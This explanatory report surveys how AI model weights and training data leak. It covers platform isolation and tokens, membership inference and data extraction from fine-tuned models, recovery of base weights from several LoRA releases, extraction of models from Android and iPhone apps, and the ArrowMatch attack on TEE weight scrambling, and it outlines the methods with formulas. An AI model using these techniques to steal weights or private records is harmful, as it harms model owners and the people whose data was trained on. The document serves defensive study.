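**Isolation between customers** is mainly the host's job. Replicate's repairs, for example, included encrypting internal traffic and removing privileges that a container does not need. A customer with a valuable model can also pay for dedicated machines. None of these measures would have stopped ModeLeak, because the hostile model and the models it exposed were in the same customer's project. A company can reduce that risk by dividing its models among several projects. If it keeps 20 fine-tuned models in one project, a single poisoned model may expose all 20. Spreading them evenly over four projects limits the exposure to five, and testing unfamiliar models in a separate, empty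 project keeps a poisoned one from exposing any of them.

**Narrow permissions** limit what an intruder gains from any one account. The account that runs a model needs to read that model's files and usually nothing else. The same applies to access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in. Hugging Face now offers its business customers service accounts with tokens limited to what a particular task needs. Since June 2026, it has also let them publish models from automated systems without storing a token. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier breach, in 2024, in which intruders may have read secrets stored with customers' apps. After that breach, Hugging Face dropped tokens that covered a whole organization.

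Tokens do leak. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. Ayrey's company sells a tool for finding them, and the total includes credentials for databases, cloud storage and many other things besides models. Even so, the finding is a strong argument for tokens that expire soon and grant very little access. The July intrusion supports the same conclusion from the host's side. Hugging Face's permissions blocked the intruder 84 times, but because it kept 136 keys in one place, a single success gave the intruder a great deal of access.

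**Customer-held keys** work best on files that are not in use. If NovelAI had encrypted its weights and kept the key elsewhere, the intruder would have got the code and a useless model file. Large cloud companies let customers control the keys to their stored data, which also protects discarded disks and old backups. But the platform must use the key whenever it runs the model, so hostile code running under the platform's own account, as in the first Vertex AI flaw, may receive the decrypted file. The customer can still withdraw the key after a breach, which locks any copy that is still encrypted. Releasing the key only to approved hardware, a method covered later, further reduces the risk.

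**Scanning uploaded models** means searching them for code that should not be there. Scanners look for suspicious patterns and can miss new ones, so refusing pickle files and accepting only safetensors is safer. Scanning is not much use for a container like Replicate's, which is meant to contain code. A scanner that checked only models would also have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, because the code came in with a dataset. To address the upload flaw at Google, the customer can calculate a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, before sending the model, and the platform can refuse to load a file that does not match it.

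**Logs of model downloads** cannot prevent a theft, but without them the owner may never learn of one. A useful log records which account read which model, when, and how much data it took. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, and AI models helped the company reconstruct events in hours instead of the usual days. Alarms based on the amount of data, like RAND's limits on output, work poorly for small adapters. Alarms for unfamiliar accounts or destinations are more likely to detect their theft. The log must also cover the host's own accounts. In the first Vertex AI flaw, Google's service agent would have been the account reading the files, so a log limited to the customer's employees would have missed the access.

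## What a released fine-tuned model reveals about its data and its base model

A thief who takes a fine-tuned model from a hosting platform gets a working product and may also get some of the records it was trained on. These are often medical, legal or business records that outsiders have never seen, and the datasets tend to be small. Ten thousand records of 2,000 characters each are about 20 MB, so the 168 MB adapter described earlier would have room for them several times over. Training leaves traces of the records in the weights, though it does not store them as a database would. If the base model is confidential, a company's releases can expose it too.

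### Memorization and how to test for it

A model has memorized a training text if it can reproduce that text. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used a common test for this in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They gave a model the first 50 tokens (word pieces) of a training text and had it repeatedly add the most likely next token. If the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly, they counted the text as memorized.

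Attackers can try to test for membership or extract data. A membership test estimates whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Data extraction gets the text of a record out of the model. Extraction proves more because, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) explains, extracted text must have been memorized and therefore must have been in the training data. A successful membership test does not mean that anyone can extract the record.

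A claim that text was extracted from a model's training data needs a control, such as text written after the model was trained. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) re-examines a procedure that had produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure made Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model's training. The procedure therefore could not show that the model had memorized the Gretzky line, although it may well have.

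### Membership tests on fine-tuned models

Most membership tests start from the model's loss on a text, which measures how badly it predicts each successive token. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training records more than on similar records. But predictable texts have a low loss anyway, so a good test compares the fine-tuned model with its base model:

score = loss under the base model − loss under the fine-tuned model

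A high score suggests that the record was in the fine-tuning data. The base model is usually public, and a published adapter normally includes its name.

Researchers often report a test's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations or 8,000 medical exam questions. After three passes through the data, the best tests had AUCs of 0.765 for the news articles, 0.721 for the conversations and 0.775 for the medical questions. The best test that didn't use the base model had an AUC of 0.689 on the medical questions. After ten passes the AUC could approach 1, so overtraining a model makes its data much easier to identify.

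*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that improves on the simple average. Fine-tuning makes a field's technical terms much easier to predict, even in texts that were not in the training data, and these large changes hide the smaller signs of membership. The test therefore slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts it better than the base model does. Across eleven datasets, the test had an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of records from outside the training data, it correctly identified 14.6 percent of the training records.

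Another test is to show the model similar texts just before the record. These texts help the model predict an unfamiliar record but add little if it has already learned the record. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.942 for this method on medical dialogues. On a set of news articles, the method caught 51.8 percent of the training records at the same 1 percent false-alarm rate.

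A positive result is more reliable when a larger share of the candidate records were in the training data. If 100 out of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, the window test would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only 13 percent of its positive results would be right. If half of the candidates were in the training data, 94 percent would be right.

Tests for whether a particular record was in a model's training data need the probability the model assigns to each token, which some online services withhold but anyone with the weights can calculate. A positive result could reveal that a particular person was a clinic's patient, or support a company's suspicion that a rival trained on its documents. It gives a competitor no new text, because the tester must already have the record.

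### Getting the records out

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) collects earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences. Borkar and colleagues found rates across much of that range when they fine-tuned models from three families on a million web texts. The 12-billion-weight Pythia model memorized 0.33 percent, or about 3,300 texts, while the large models from the Qwen-3 and OLMo-2 families memorized 3.45 and 8.90 percent. The choice of base model can therefore greatly affect how much private text a release contains.

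Their test favors the attacker by supplying the first 50 tokens of each text. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, instead let models generate text freely from a start marker. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on scientific papers, repeating each one 20 times. When they updated all the weights, a plagiarism detector found paraphrases of the training data in more than half of the outputs. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero. This is compatible with LoRA-Leak's results, since an adapter can change a model's predictions enough to reveal which texts were in its training data without making the model reproduce them. LoRA's protection also depends on the settings. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, a student thesis that used Llama 2 and reports of drug side effects, Savine (2025) found that higher-rank adapters memorized more, though the increases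 became smaller as rank rose.

Chat models can also reveal their fine-tuning data when prompted with the special markers that their training introduces around each turn of a conversation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used this method and found that the models tended to produce text like their fine-tuning examples, with many of the outputs being exact or very close copies. The researchers could confirm this because they had chosen models with published training data, such as OLMo 2. A thief would not have the training data to compare against, but can generate many texts and use a membership test to pick out the most likely copies, as *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes.

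Further training may cause a model to recite training data that it does not normally reproduce. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface led it to output pieces of New York Times articles memorized in earlier training. The recipient of an exported model could try the same on its own copy.

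### Finding substitutes for the training data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find public texts that would have the same effect in fine-tuning as the private ones. Each training example shifts the weights slightly in some direction, and these shifts add up during fine-tuning. The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights therefore roughly indicates what data caused it.

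Their method, SELECT, takes a large pool of public texts and has the fine-tuned model label them. For each text *x*, it calculates *g*(*x*), the push that training on *x* would give. It then looks for a set of texts whose combined push agrees best with the actual change, by maximizing

Σ *g*(*x*) · (θ_fine-tuned − θ_base)

where θ stands for the weights. SELECT adds texts one at a time and takes account of those already chosen, because simply taking the highest-scoring texts gives many near-duplicates. To save computation, it uses only the last layer of the model. It also repeats the comparison at points between the base and final weights, as a stand-in for the intermediate versions that the attacker never sees.

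The researchers tested SELECT on classifiers made from GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. They chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them.

| Task | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with SELECT's passages | Accuracy with the true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Opinions in film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

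SELECT closed 64 percent of the gap between random and true data on the news task, but only 41 and 33 percent on the other two. It also worked on Llama-3.2 3B, a text-generating model, where it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.31 with random texts to 2.30. The true data gave 2.01.

The texts SELECT chose were only slightly closer to the private ones than random texts were. On a measure of the distance in meaning between two datasets, its news selection scored 1.07 and a random one 1.11, while genuine training texts scored 0.685 in a separate check. SELECT therefore recovers some of the data's usefulness but not the private records themselves, unless they are already in the public pool. It also needs a suitable pool. When the researchers used film reviews to imitate the news classifier, accuracy was 36.3 percent, and guessing among the four topics would give 25 percent.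 A manufacturer's fault reports may have no good public equivalent. The attack also requires the base weights, and the experiments used only small models and short texts.

Anyone who has the fine-tuned model can already run it, so substitute data is mainly useful for building a different model with the same skill. Other methods show more directly what a model was trained for. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned models' predictions on the same texts and ranks the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in ordinary language. Either method could expose a confidential project without revealing any training records.

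### Recovering a confidential base model

A developer may keep its base model secret, because the model is valuable or lacks safety training, and release only fine-tuned versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that an attacker can recover the base model's weights from several such releases. The attack applies when the developer has used LoRA and merged each adapter into the base weights, so that recipients see only the sum of the two.

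For any one table of weights, release number *i* is *W* + *M*ᵢ. The base table *W* is the same in every release, and the change *M*ᵢ is different each time but always has a low rank, meaning that two thin tables can express it. One release is not enough to separate the two parts. With several, the attacker can look for a single *W* that leaves only a low-rank remainder in every release:

1. Take the average of all the releases as a first guess at *W*.
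2. Subtract the guess from each release and keep only the strongest low-rank part of what remains. This is the estimate of *M*ᵢ.
3. Subtract each *M*ᵢ from its release, average the results to get a better guess at *W*, and repeat.

The attack recovers a base model's original weights from several fine-tuned versions of it, without using training data or running the model. Five fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, made with adapters from a public marketplace, were enough to recover the original weights almost exactly. For the language model Mistral-7B, the researchers used 12 versions trained on example conversations, or eight trained on human preferences. They report that recovering Mistral's weights took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

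The researchers used public base models in these experiments, which let them check their results. They knew of no developer that had yet released several LoRA versions of a secret base. The danger is clearest for a company that sells each customer a customized model, because a thief who collected copies from eight or twelve customers might be able to recover the base, even though a single copy would not be enough.

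*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) showed that an image model's LoRA weights can also reveal how many images it was fine-tuned on. Ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, is harder to undo. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that only 2 of 339 tables were identical in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but that alone would not stop the attack, since a merged adapter also changes whole tables. The greater obstacle is that fine-tuning, as modeled in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), produces a low-rank change plus something resembling random noise. The attack cannot remove that noise, so it would probably recover only an approximate base model.

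Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence once the models were public. Before release, a developer can limit the number of versions it fine-tunes from one base model, or update all the weights instead of using LoRA. But Wang and Li's results suggest that updating all the weights makes the private training text easier to extract.

### Defences and what they cost

Removing secrets before training is the most reliable defence, because nobody can extract a password or a name that was not in the training data. Removing duplicates also helps, since repetition encourages memorization, but it is not enough. Borkar and colleagues used web texts with no duplicate sequences, and their models still memorized some passages, mainly predictable, repetitive ones. Company forms and standard letters often contain similar passages.

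Differentially private training gives a mathematical guarantee. It limits how far any one record can push the weights and adds random noise to the pushes. Following the definition in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that differ in one record. For every set *S* of possible trained models, the training method *A* must satisfy

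Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

In differential privacy, a small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without any one record, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee holds whatever a recipient later does to the weights, as long as the recipient does not use the private data again. But it covers single records, so a secret formula that appears in 500 documents gets much weaker protection.

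In LoRA-Leak's experiments, private training with ε = 10 cut the best AUCs to between 0.52 and 0.54, little better than guessing. Training took 7 to 31 times as long, and the reported losses imply that perplexity rose by 4 to 15 percent. With ε = 0.1, perplexity rose by 24 to 139 percent, while the AUCs barely fell further. Ran and colleagues judged private training impractical and preferred dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training. Dropout cut the AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality, but it offers no privacy guarantee.

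Newer methods have somewhat reduced the loss of quality from private training. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the limits and noise during training, which lowered perplexity by an average of 5.4 percent on models up to Mistral-7B. But *DP-SelFT* (2026) still describes a substantial loss of quality as common.

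A company can also keep its fine-tuned model and release a smaller one distilled from it. Borkar and colleagues' distilled Pythia model, with 1.4 billion weights, memorized 0.07 percent of the texts, compared with 0.17 percent for a model of the same size fine-tuned directly. The distilled model memorized only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the large model had memorized and the directly fine-tuned one had not. Its perplexity was about 11 percent higher than the large model's, but slightly lower than that of the directly fine-tuned one. This distilled model was trained on the large model's probabilities; training on text generated by the large model instead passed on 2.7 times as many of the texts that only the large model had memorized. The experiment measured extraction, so it does not establish that a distilled model would resist membership tests.

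### When the data is the asset at risk

A developer that spends millions training on public text mainly risks losing its weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' records mainly risks exposing those records, because it can cheaply repeat the training on a newer base model but cannot make a leaked record confidential again. Even a memorization rate of 0.33 percent could mean a serious breach for the hospital, although the memorized fragments would be nearly worthless to a competitor as a training set.

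When a company's data is commercially valuable but not personal, its competitors want the skill that the model learned from it, and they can get that skill by running or distilling the exported model. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it hides individual records while trying to preserve what the model learned from all of them. If some records must never leak, the company can export only a model that was never trained on them and keep the records in a database on its own servers, where the model can look them up when needed.

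## Models shipped inside phone apps

An app that can recognize a face or read a bank card offline contains the model that does it, so everyone who installs the app gets a copy. Unlike a hospital or manufacturer that exports a fine-tuned model, the app's developer usually doesn't know who will receive it. Most models in phone apps are tiny compared with language models, but they are probably the most common kind of exported model. Researchers have unpacked more than 300,000 Android app packages to find out how well developers protect the models inside.

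### Models with no protection

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their tool unpacked each app and searched its program libraries for words associated with machine-learning software, such as "tensorflow". It then looked for files with names or locations typical of models, ignoring files of 8 KB or less.

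To tell whether a model was encrypted, the tool calculated the file's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its bytes are:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with the value *i*. The maximum is 8 bits per byte. Encrypted files come very close to it, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, so the researchers set the threshold at 7.99.

Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps with models inside, and 602 of these (41 percent) had no encryption. Copying an unencrypted model takes about as much skill as opening a zip file. Google Play had the lowest share of apps with encrypted models, at 26 percent, compared with 66 percent at the Chinese app store 360 Mobile Assistant. The researchers thought Chinese developers might be more aware of the danger or face more of it. Ready-made tools probably helped too, since more than 79 percent of the apps built with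 software from SenseTime, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition models, had encrypted models.

Two later studies also found many unprotected models. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined 62,583 apps, and *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ran Sun and colleagues' detection tool on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. The percentages vary partly because many apps contain the same model and the studies did not all count duplicates the same way.

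| Study | Unit counted | Number | Share unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Apps with models | 1,468 | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | Models in those apps | 6,522 | 65% |
| Deng and colleagues | Distinct models | 245 | 72% |
| Nayan and colleagues | All models | About 16,500 | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues | Distinct models | About 3,000 | 34% |

(Sun and colleagues give 77 percent for the second row, but their own counts, 4,254 out of 6,522, come to 65.)

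Nayan and colleagues found that the share of unprotected models had been rising, even though developers had more protection tools to choose from. The researchers suspected that the tools were too specialized, because most work only with one vendor's products or one brand of machine-learning software, and app developers use many. Slow decryption is unlikely to be the reason, since decrypting a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 took 0.02 seconds.

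### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Like other encrypted models, an app's model is decrypted in memory while it runs, and that memory is controlled by the phone's owner, the person the developer is trying to keep out. The decryption key also reaches the phone, either inside the app or from a server. The owner can remove the operating system's restrictions and use a tool such as Frida to insert code into the running app. That code can record the key as the app uses it, or copy the model once the app has decrypted it.

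Sun and colleagues' second tool usually waited until an app was about to release a large block of memory, by which time the block contained the whole model in readable form. The tool recognized models by words such as "conv1", a common layer name, or by finding a block the same size as the encrypted file.

Researchers tried to extract models from 82 apps. In most of them, they could not get the model to run, often because a bank or loan app required a local bank account or phone number. They extracted a model from 18 of the 29 apps whose models did run, or 62 percent (the published figure is 66). Because many developers buy the same models from the same suppliers, those 18 models affected 347 apps.

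Extra layers of encryption did not help. One loan app encrypted each of its models and then the archive that held them, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. A malware-detection app left its model readable but encrypted the description of the inputs the model expected. The researchers captured that description as the app decrypted it.

Some suppliers' software checks a licence file before it decrypts the model. App developers left this file unprotected in their apps, so a thief could copy it and use the supplier's software as if they had paid. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They thought many of these uses were probably illegal.

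However, Nayan and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original study, later tried the memory attack on ten encrypted models and did not obtain a complete, usable copy of any of them. Some apps would not run with Frida attached, and others required a local phone number or bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory, and it supported only two file formats. Most of these obstacles were not designed to protect the model, and a thief with a local bank account or a newer tool would avoid some of them.

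Encryption is good at preventing bulk copying, but it will do little to deter a competitor who wants one particular model. A script can unpack thousands of apps overnight, while a memory attack needs a person to install each app, find the feature that uses the model and check the result. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours per app.

### Using a model without decrypting it

*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't require searching the memory. An app already contains everything it needs to check the licence, decrypt the model, load it, prepare an input and read the answer. An attacker who can make the app perform these steps on demand can use the model without seeing its weights.

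The tool DeMistify exploits the way Android apps are built. Most of an app's ordinary code is in Java, which is fairly easy to analyse, but the model usually runs in a compiled library that is harder to analyse. The Java code must call this library through a few functions with recognizable names. DeMistify finds these functions and traces backwards to the few pieces of Java code that set up the model and pass data to it. It then works out the order and settings needed to call those pieces, and writes a script that calls them inside the running app with inputs the attacker chooses.

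One of the apps, from a finance company, lets customers log in with their faces. The script creates the app's face-recognition object, which makes the app check its licence and load its model. The script can then submit any picture for analysis. The attacker does not need an account or even the login screen, so the method avoids the obstacle that most often stopped the memory attacks.

DeMistify worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps, or 83 percent. Of the 1,511 apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats, which can make a stolen file useless to anyone without the right software. DeMistify still worked on 88 percent of those 821, because the app can read its own format. Code obfuscation that only renames functions did not stop it either.

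The sample behind the 83 percent figure included apps with unencrypted models, so the figure does not measure the success rate against encryption. The study also covered only Android and left out apps that run their models entirely in Java. It assumed that ordinary tools could unpack the app, so the result provides little evidence about the most heavily protected apps.

Reuse gives the attacker black-box access without the logging and limits an owner can apply on its own server. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run the app on cloud servers and offer the model as a free online service. An attacker could also collect enough of the model's answers to distil a new model. Reuse is still less useful than a readable copy, because the attacker cannot alter the weights and must keep the original app running to get answers.

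### The same models on iPhones

Apple's system is more closed, and *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind to cover iPhone apps. It found 1,883 models in 334 of the 2,907 apps collected. The models averaged only 0.45 MB, and most of those studied in detail processed images, for example to smooth skin in photographs or read text.

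Apple's Core ML was the most common format, accounting for 37 percent of the models whose format the researchers could confirm. According to Hu and colleagues, outsiders can see how a Core ML model is built but have difficulty extracting its weights. Google's TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite together accounted for another 42 percent, and their weights are readable.

Most companies with an iPhone app also have an Android one. Hu and colleagues found 62 Core ML models whose exact counterparts were in the Android versions of the same apps, in readable TensorFlow Lite files. Anyone who wanted one of these models could get it by downloading the Android app.

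The researchers used this to attack ten Core ML models, including one that identifies plants and animals. They took each model's Android counterpart, rebuilt it in a format that allowed further training, and used the rebuilt model to make slightly altered pictures that it would misclassify. On average, 75 percent of these attacks also fooled the iPhone model. Apple's protection did little for these models because their owners had also published them for Android without it.

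### What a stolen app model is worth

Sun and colleagues estimated what a thief could save by stealing a model, based on either the price of a licence or the cost of developing a similar model. Face++, a Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a version that worked offline on any number of devices. The researchers put the cost of development at $772,040: $9,000 for labelling 750,000 pictures, $38,040 for storage and computing, and $725,000 for a year's pay for five engineers at the rates of large AI companies. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how many engineers the work needs. The researchers called their analysis subjective, and their figures are not losses that any company had reported.

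A supplier can lose more from a leak than the developer of a single app can, because it may sell the same model to all its customers. Its rivals could then offer the same quality at a lower price. The legal dispute over a copied video-filter model in the B612 camera app, covered later, shows that developers consider such models worth defending legally.

Model theft can also make apps less secure. Of the 1,468 apps, 872 had models for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. One such model was in 81 apps. A fraudster with a copy could privately test ways to fool it until one worked, then try the same method on all 81.

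Sun and colleagues warned 12 major companies whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of the two was waiting for better hardware.

### Newer protections and language models

Developers can already buy or download protections, mainly encryption and code obfuscation. Samsung and Apple offer encryption for models on their phones, but Nayan and colleagues note that Samsung's system decrypts the model into ordinary memory and that Apple's works similarly. Other tools remove a model's descriptive text or convert the model into program code. These tools make a model harder to understand, but an attacker may still be able to run it.

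Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 papers from 2019 to 2025, 44 of them about defences, and classes 27 of the defences as protecting intellectual property. Many of these run all or part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor that confidential computing relies on.

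Several other protections rely on software alone. ModelObfuscator disguises a model's names, weights and structure, but makes the app larger. CustomDLCoder turns the model into ordinary program code, so there is no separate model file to steal. MMGuard makes the model give wrong answers unless the app supplies a secret signature with each input. All three should make a copied file less useful, but they would probably not stop an attack like DeMistify, in which the genuine app runs the model and supplies any secret it needs.

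Attackers' tools have also improved. Developers often convert a model into a form that can be run but not trained further, which limits what a thief can do with it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converted 92.6 percent of 244 such models back into a form suitable for further work. Another tool, REDLC, recovered the original design of 18 common models from compiled code with 99 percent accuracy.

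The review accepted defences that their inventors had tested on standard benchmark systems, so a method's inclusion does not mean that it works in a released app. Nayan and colleagues often could not get published defences to work on models from real apps. Simple file encryption was the easiest defence to use. Watermarks for models already in apps, such as those in *THEMIS* (2025), may help an owner recognize a stolen copy but do not prevent the theft.

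Only five of the 44 defences, all from 2024 or 2025, were for language models. Language models small enough for phones and web browsers are still far larger than the models in the app studies. One with 3 billion weights takes about 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, over 3,000 times the size of the average model in an iPhone app. Its size does not make it much harder to steal, because the phone or browser has to download the whole file to run the model locally, and the user controls the device, just as with a face detector.

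A stolen language model also has more uses than a stolen face detector, which can do little except detect faces. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a defence called CoreGuard, whose designers worried that thieves would use a stolen model as the base for different products. If a company has only added an adapter to a public language model, the adapter is the part worth stealing, and it is as exposed as any other file in the app.

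### Why developers ship models anyway

On-device models keep users' pictures and recordings on the phone, work without a connection and respond quickly enough for live video. They also save the developer money, because the user's phone does the computing. If an app had 10 million daily users who each made five requests, and each request cost a hundredth of a cent to handle on a server, the developer would spend $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. That is more than twice what Sun and colleagues estimated it would cost to develop a face-recognition model from scratch, so a developer could reasonably decide to accept the risk of theft.

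Other developers run their models on a server. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that did this, compared with 1,468 that had models on the phone, and 182 that did both. Most of the server models handled speech or language. Hu and colleagues looked for the Android equivalents of 226 iPhone models and found that developers had replaced 34 of them with cloud services, perhaps because Android phones vary so much in power.

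An app can also run some tasks on the phone and others on a server. Hu and colleagues observed that translation apps tend to identify the language on the phone and translate on a server. The language identifier is small and easy to replace, so losing it does little harm, and the more valuable translation model stays with the company. A scanning app could similarly find the edges of a document on the phone and send only the cropped page to a better model on a server. Users can still try to distil the server's model, and the main feature doesn't work without a connection.

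Splitting a model between phone and server is less attractive. The phone runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, so the user's picture never leaves the phone in its original form. But Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructed recognizable pictures from such results after as many as 42 layers. The user may therefore lose much of the privacy that was one reason to run the model on the phone, and the app still needs a connection. A developer whose valuable model has to work offline must instead store it on the phone and hide it from the user.

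## Splitting a model between a secure processor and an ordinary one

A developer whose model has to work offline could in principle run it inside the phone's trusted execution environment (TEE), whose contents the phone's owner cannot read. Most phones and laptops have a TEE, but its secure memory is often only about 128 MB, far too little for even a small language model. Nor can a model inside the TEE use the device's graphics processor (GPU). Running a whole model in a TEE can make it 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported an average slowdown of 112 times.

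Researchers have been trying since at least 2018 to get round this by splitting the work. The GPU, whose memory the phone's owner can read, does the heavy multiplication with scrambled weights, a technique called obfuscation. The TEE does light arithmetic and holds the secret needed to correct the GPU's results. Anyone who copies the GPU's memory should then have a file that is useless without the TEE. This could also protect a model in a car or on a computer in a customer's office. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes splitting as the mainstream approach, partly because processors that can protect a whole language model are still not widely available.

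So far, attackers have broken most of the schemes that scramble weights cheaply. They did it by exploiting the way companies make fine-tuned models.

### One multiplication, scrambled and restored

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about two-thirds of a language model's computation is multiplying numbers that represent the text by tables of weights. Another quarter is multiplying numbers derived from the text by one another, and the remaining steps take less than 8 percent. Most schemes run the multiplications on the GPU and keep the remaining steps in the TEE.

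Suppose the input is a list of numbers *x* and the table of weights is *W*. Each column of *W* produces one output: the processor multiplies each input by the matching number in the column and adds up the results. A simple scheme hides the table by multiplying each column by a secret number and then putting the columns in a secret order. In matrix notation, the GPU receives

W̃ = *W D* Π

where *D* holds the secret multipliers and Π is the reordering. The GPU returns *x*W̃, and the TEE reverses the two steps:

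(*x*W̃) Π⁻¹ *D*⁻¹ = *xW*

For example, suppose a table has the columns (0.99, 0.05) and (0.58, 0.83), and the input is (1, 2). The correct outputs are 0.99 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.09 and 0.58 + 2 × 0.83 = 2.24. The scheme multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (1.16, 1.66) and (2.97, 0.15) and returns 4.48 and 3.27. The TEE swaps these back to 3.27 and 4.48, divides them by 3 and 2, and gets 1.09 and 2.24.

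The TEE does only one division per output, however long the columns are. For a table of 768 by 768 weights, the GPU does 768 multiplications for every division in the TEE.

Real systems also hide the input, because an attacker who saw enough inputs with their correct outputs could calculate the weights. The TEE adds random numbers *r* to *x*, and the GPU calculates (*x* + *r*)W̃. The TEE then subtracts *r*W̃, which it or the model's owner calculated in advance.

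### Matching columns by direction

Each column of weights is a vector, with a length and a direction. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes its length, and reordering the columns changes its position, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction either, because a fine-tuned model relies on the base model's existing capabilities. An attacker who can download the base model can therefore look for the public column closest in direction to each scrambled one.

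The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows that point in exactly the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Suppose the company in the example made its table by fine-tuning a public model whose columns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The attacker compares these with the two columns on the GPU.

| Column on the GPU | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0.6, 0.8) |
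|---|---|---|
| (1.16, 1.66) | 0.573 | 0.999 |
| (2.97, 0.15) | 0.999 | 0.640 |

The first scrambled column clearly comes from the second public column, and the second scrambled column from the first public one, so the attacker can undo the swap. Both public columns have length 1, while the scrambled ones have lengths 2.03 and 2.97. Shrinking the scrambled columns to length 1 gives (0.999, 0.050) and (0.573, 0.820), which are within about 1 percent of the private columns.

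The correct match is even more obvious in a real model. Wang and colleagues measured cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) in three models. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from the public column it came from and 0.80 from the next closest. Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this matching to restore the order and estimate the lengths. It then corrects the lengths by training the copy on a set of the protected model's answers, less than 1 percent as large as the original training set.

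ArrowMatch was tested on five published schemes. On average, its copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without access to the scrambled weights. Copies made from unprotected weights were 1.70 times as accurate as that baseline, so the scrambling gave almost no protection. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights.

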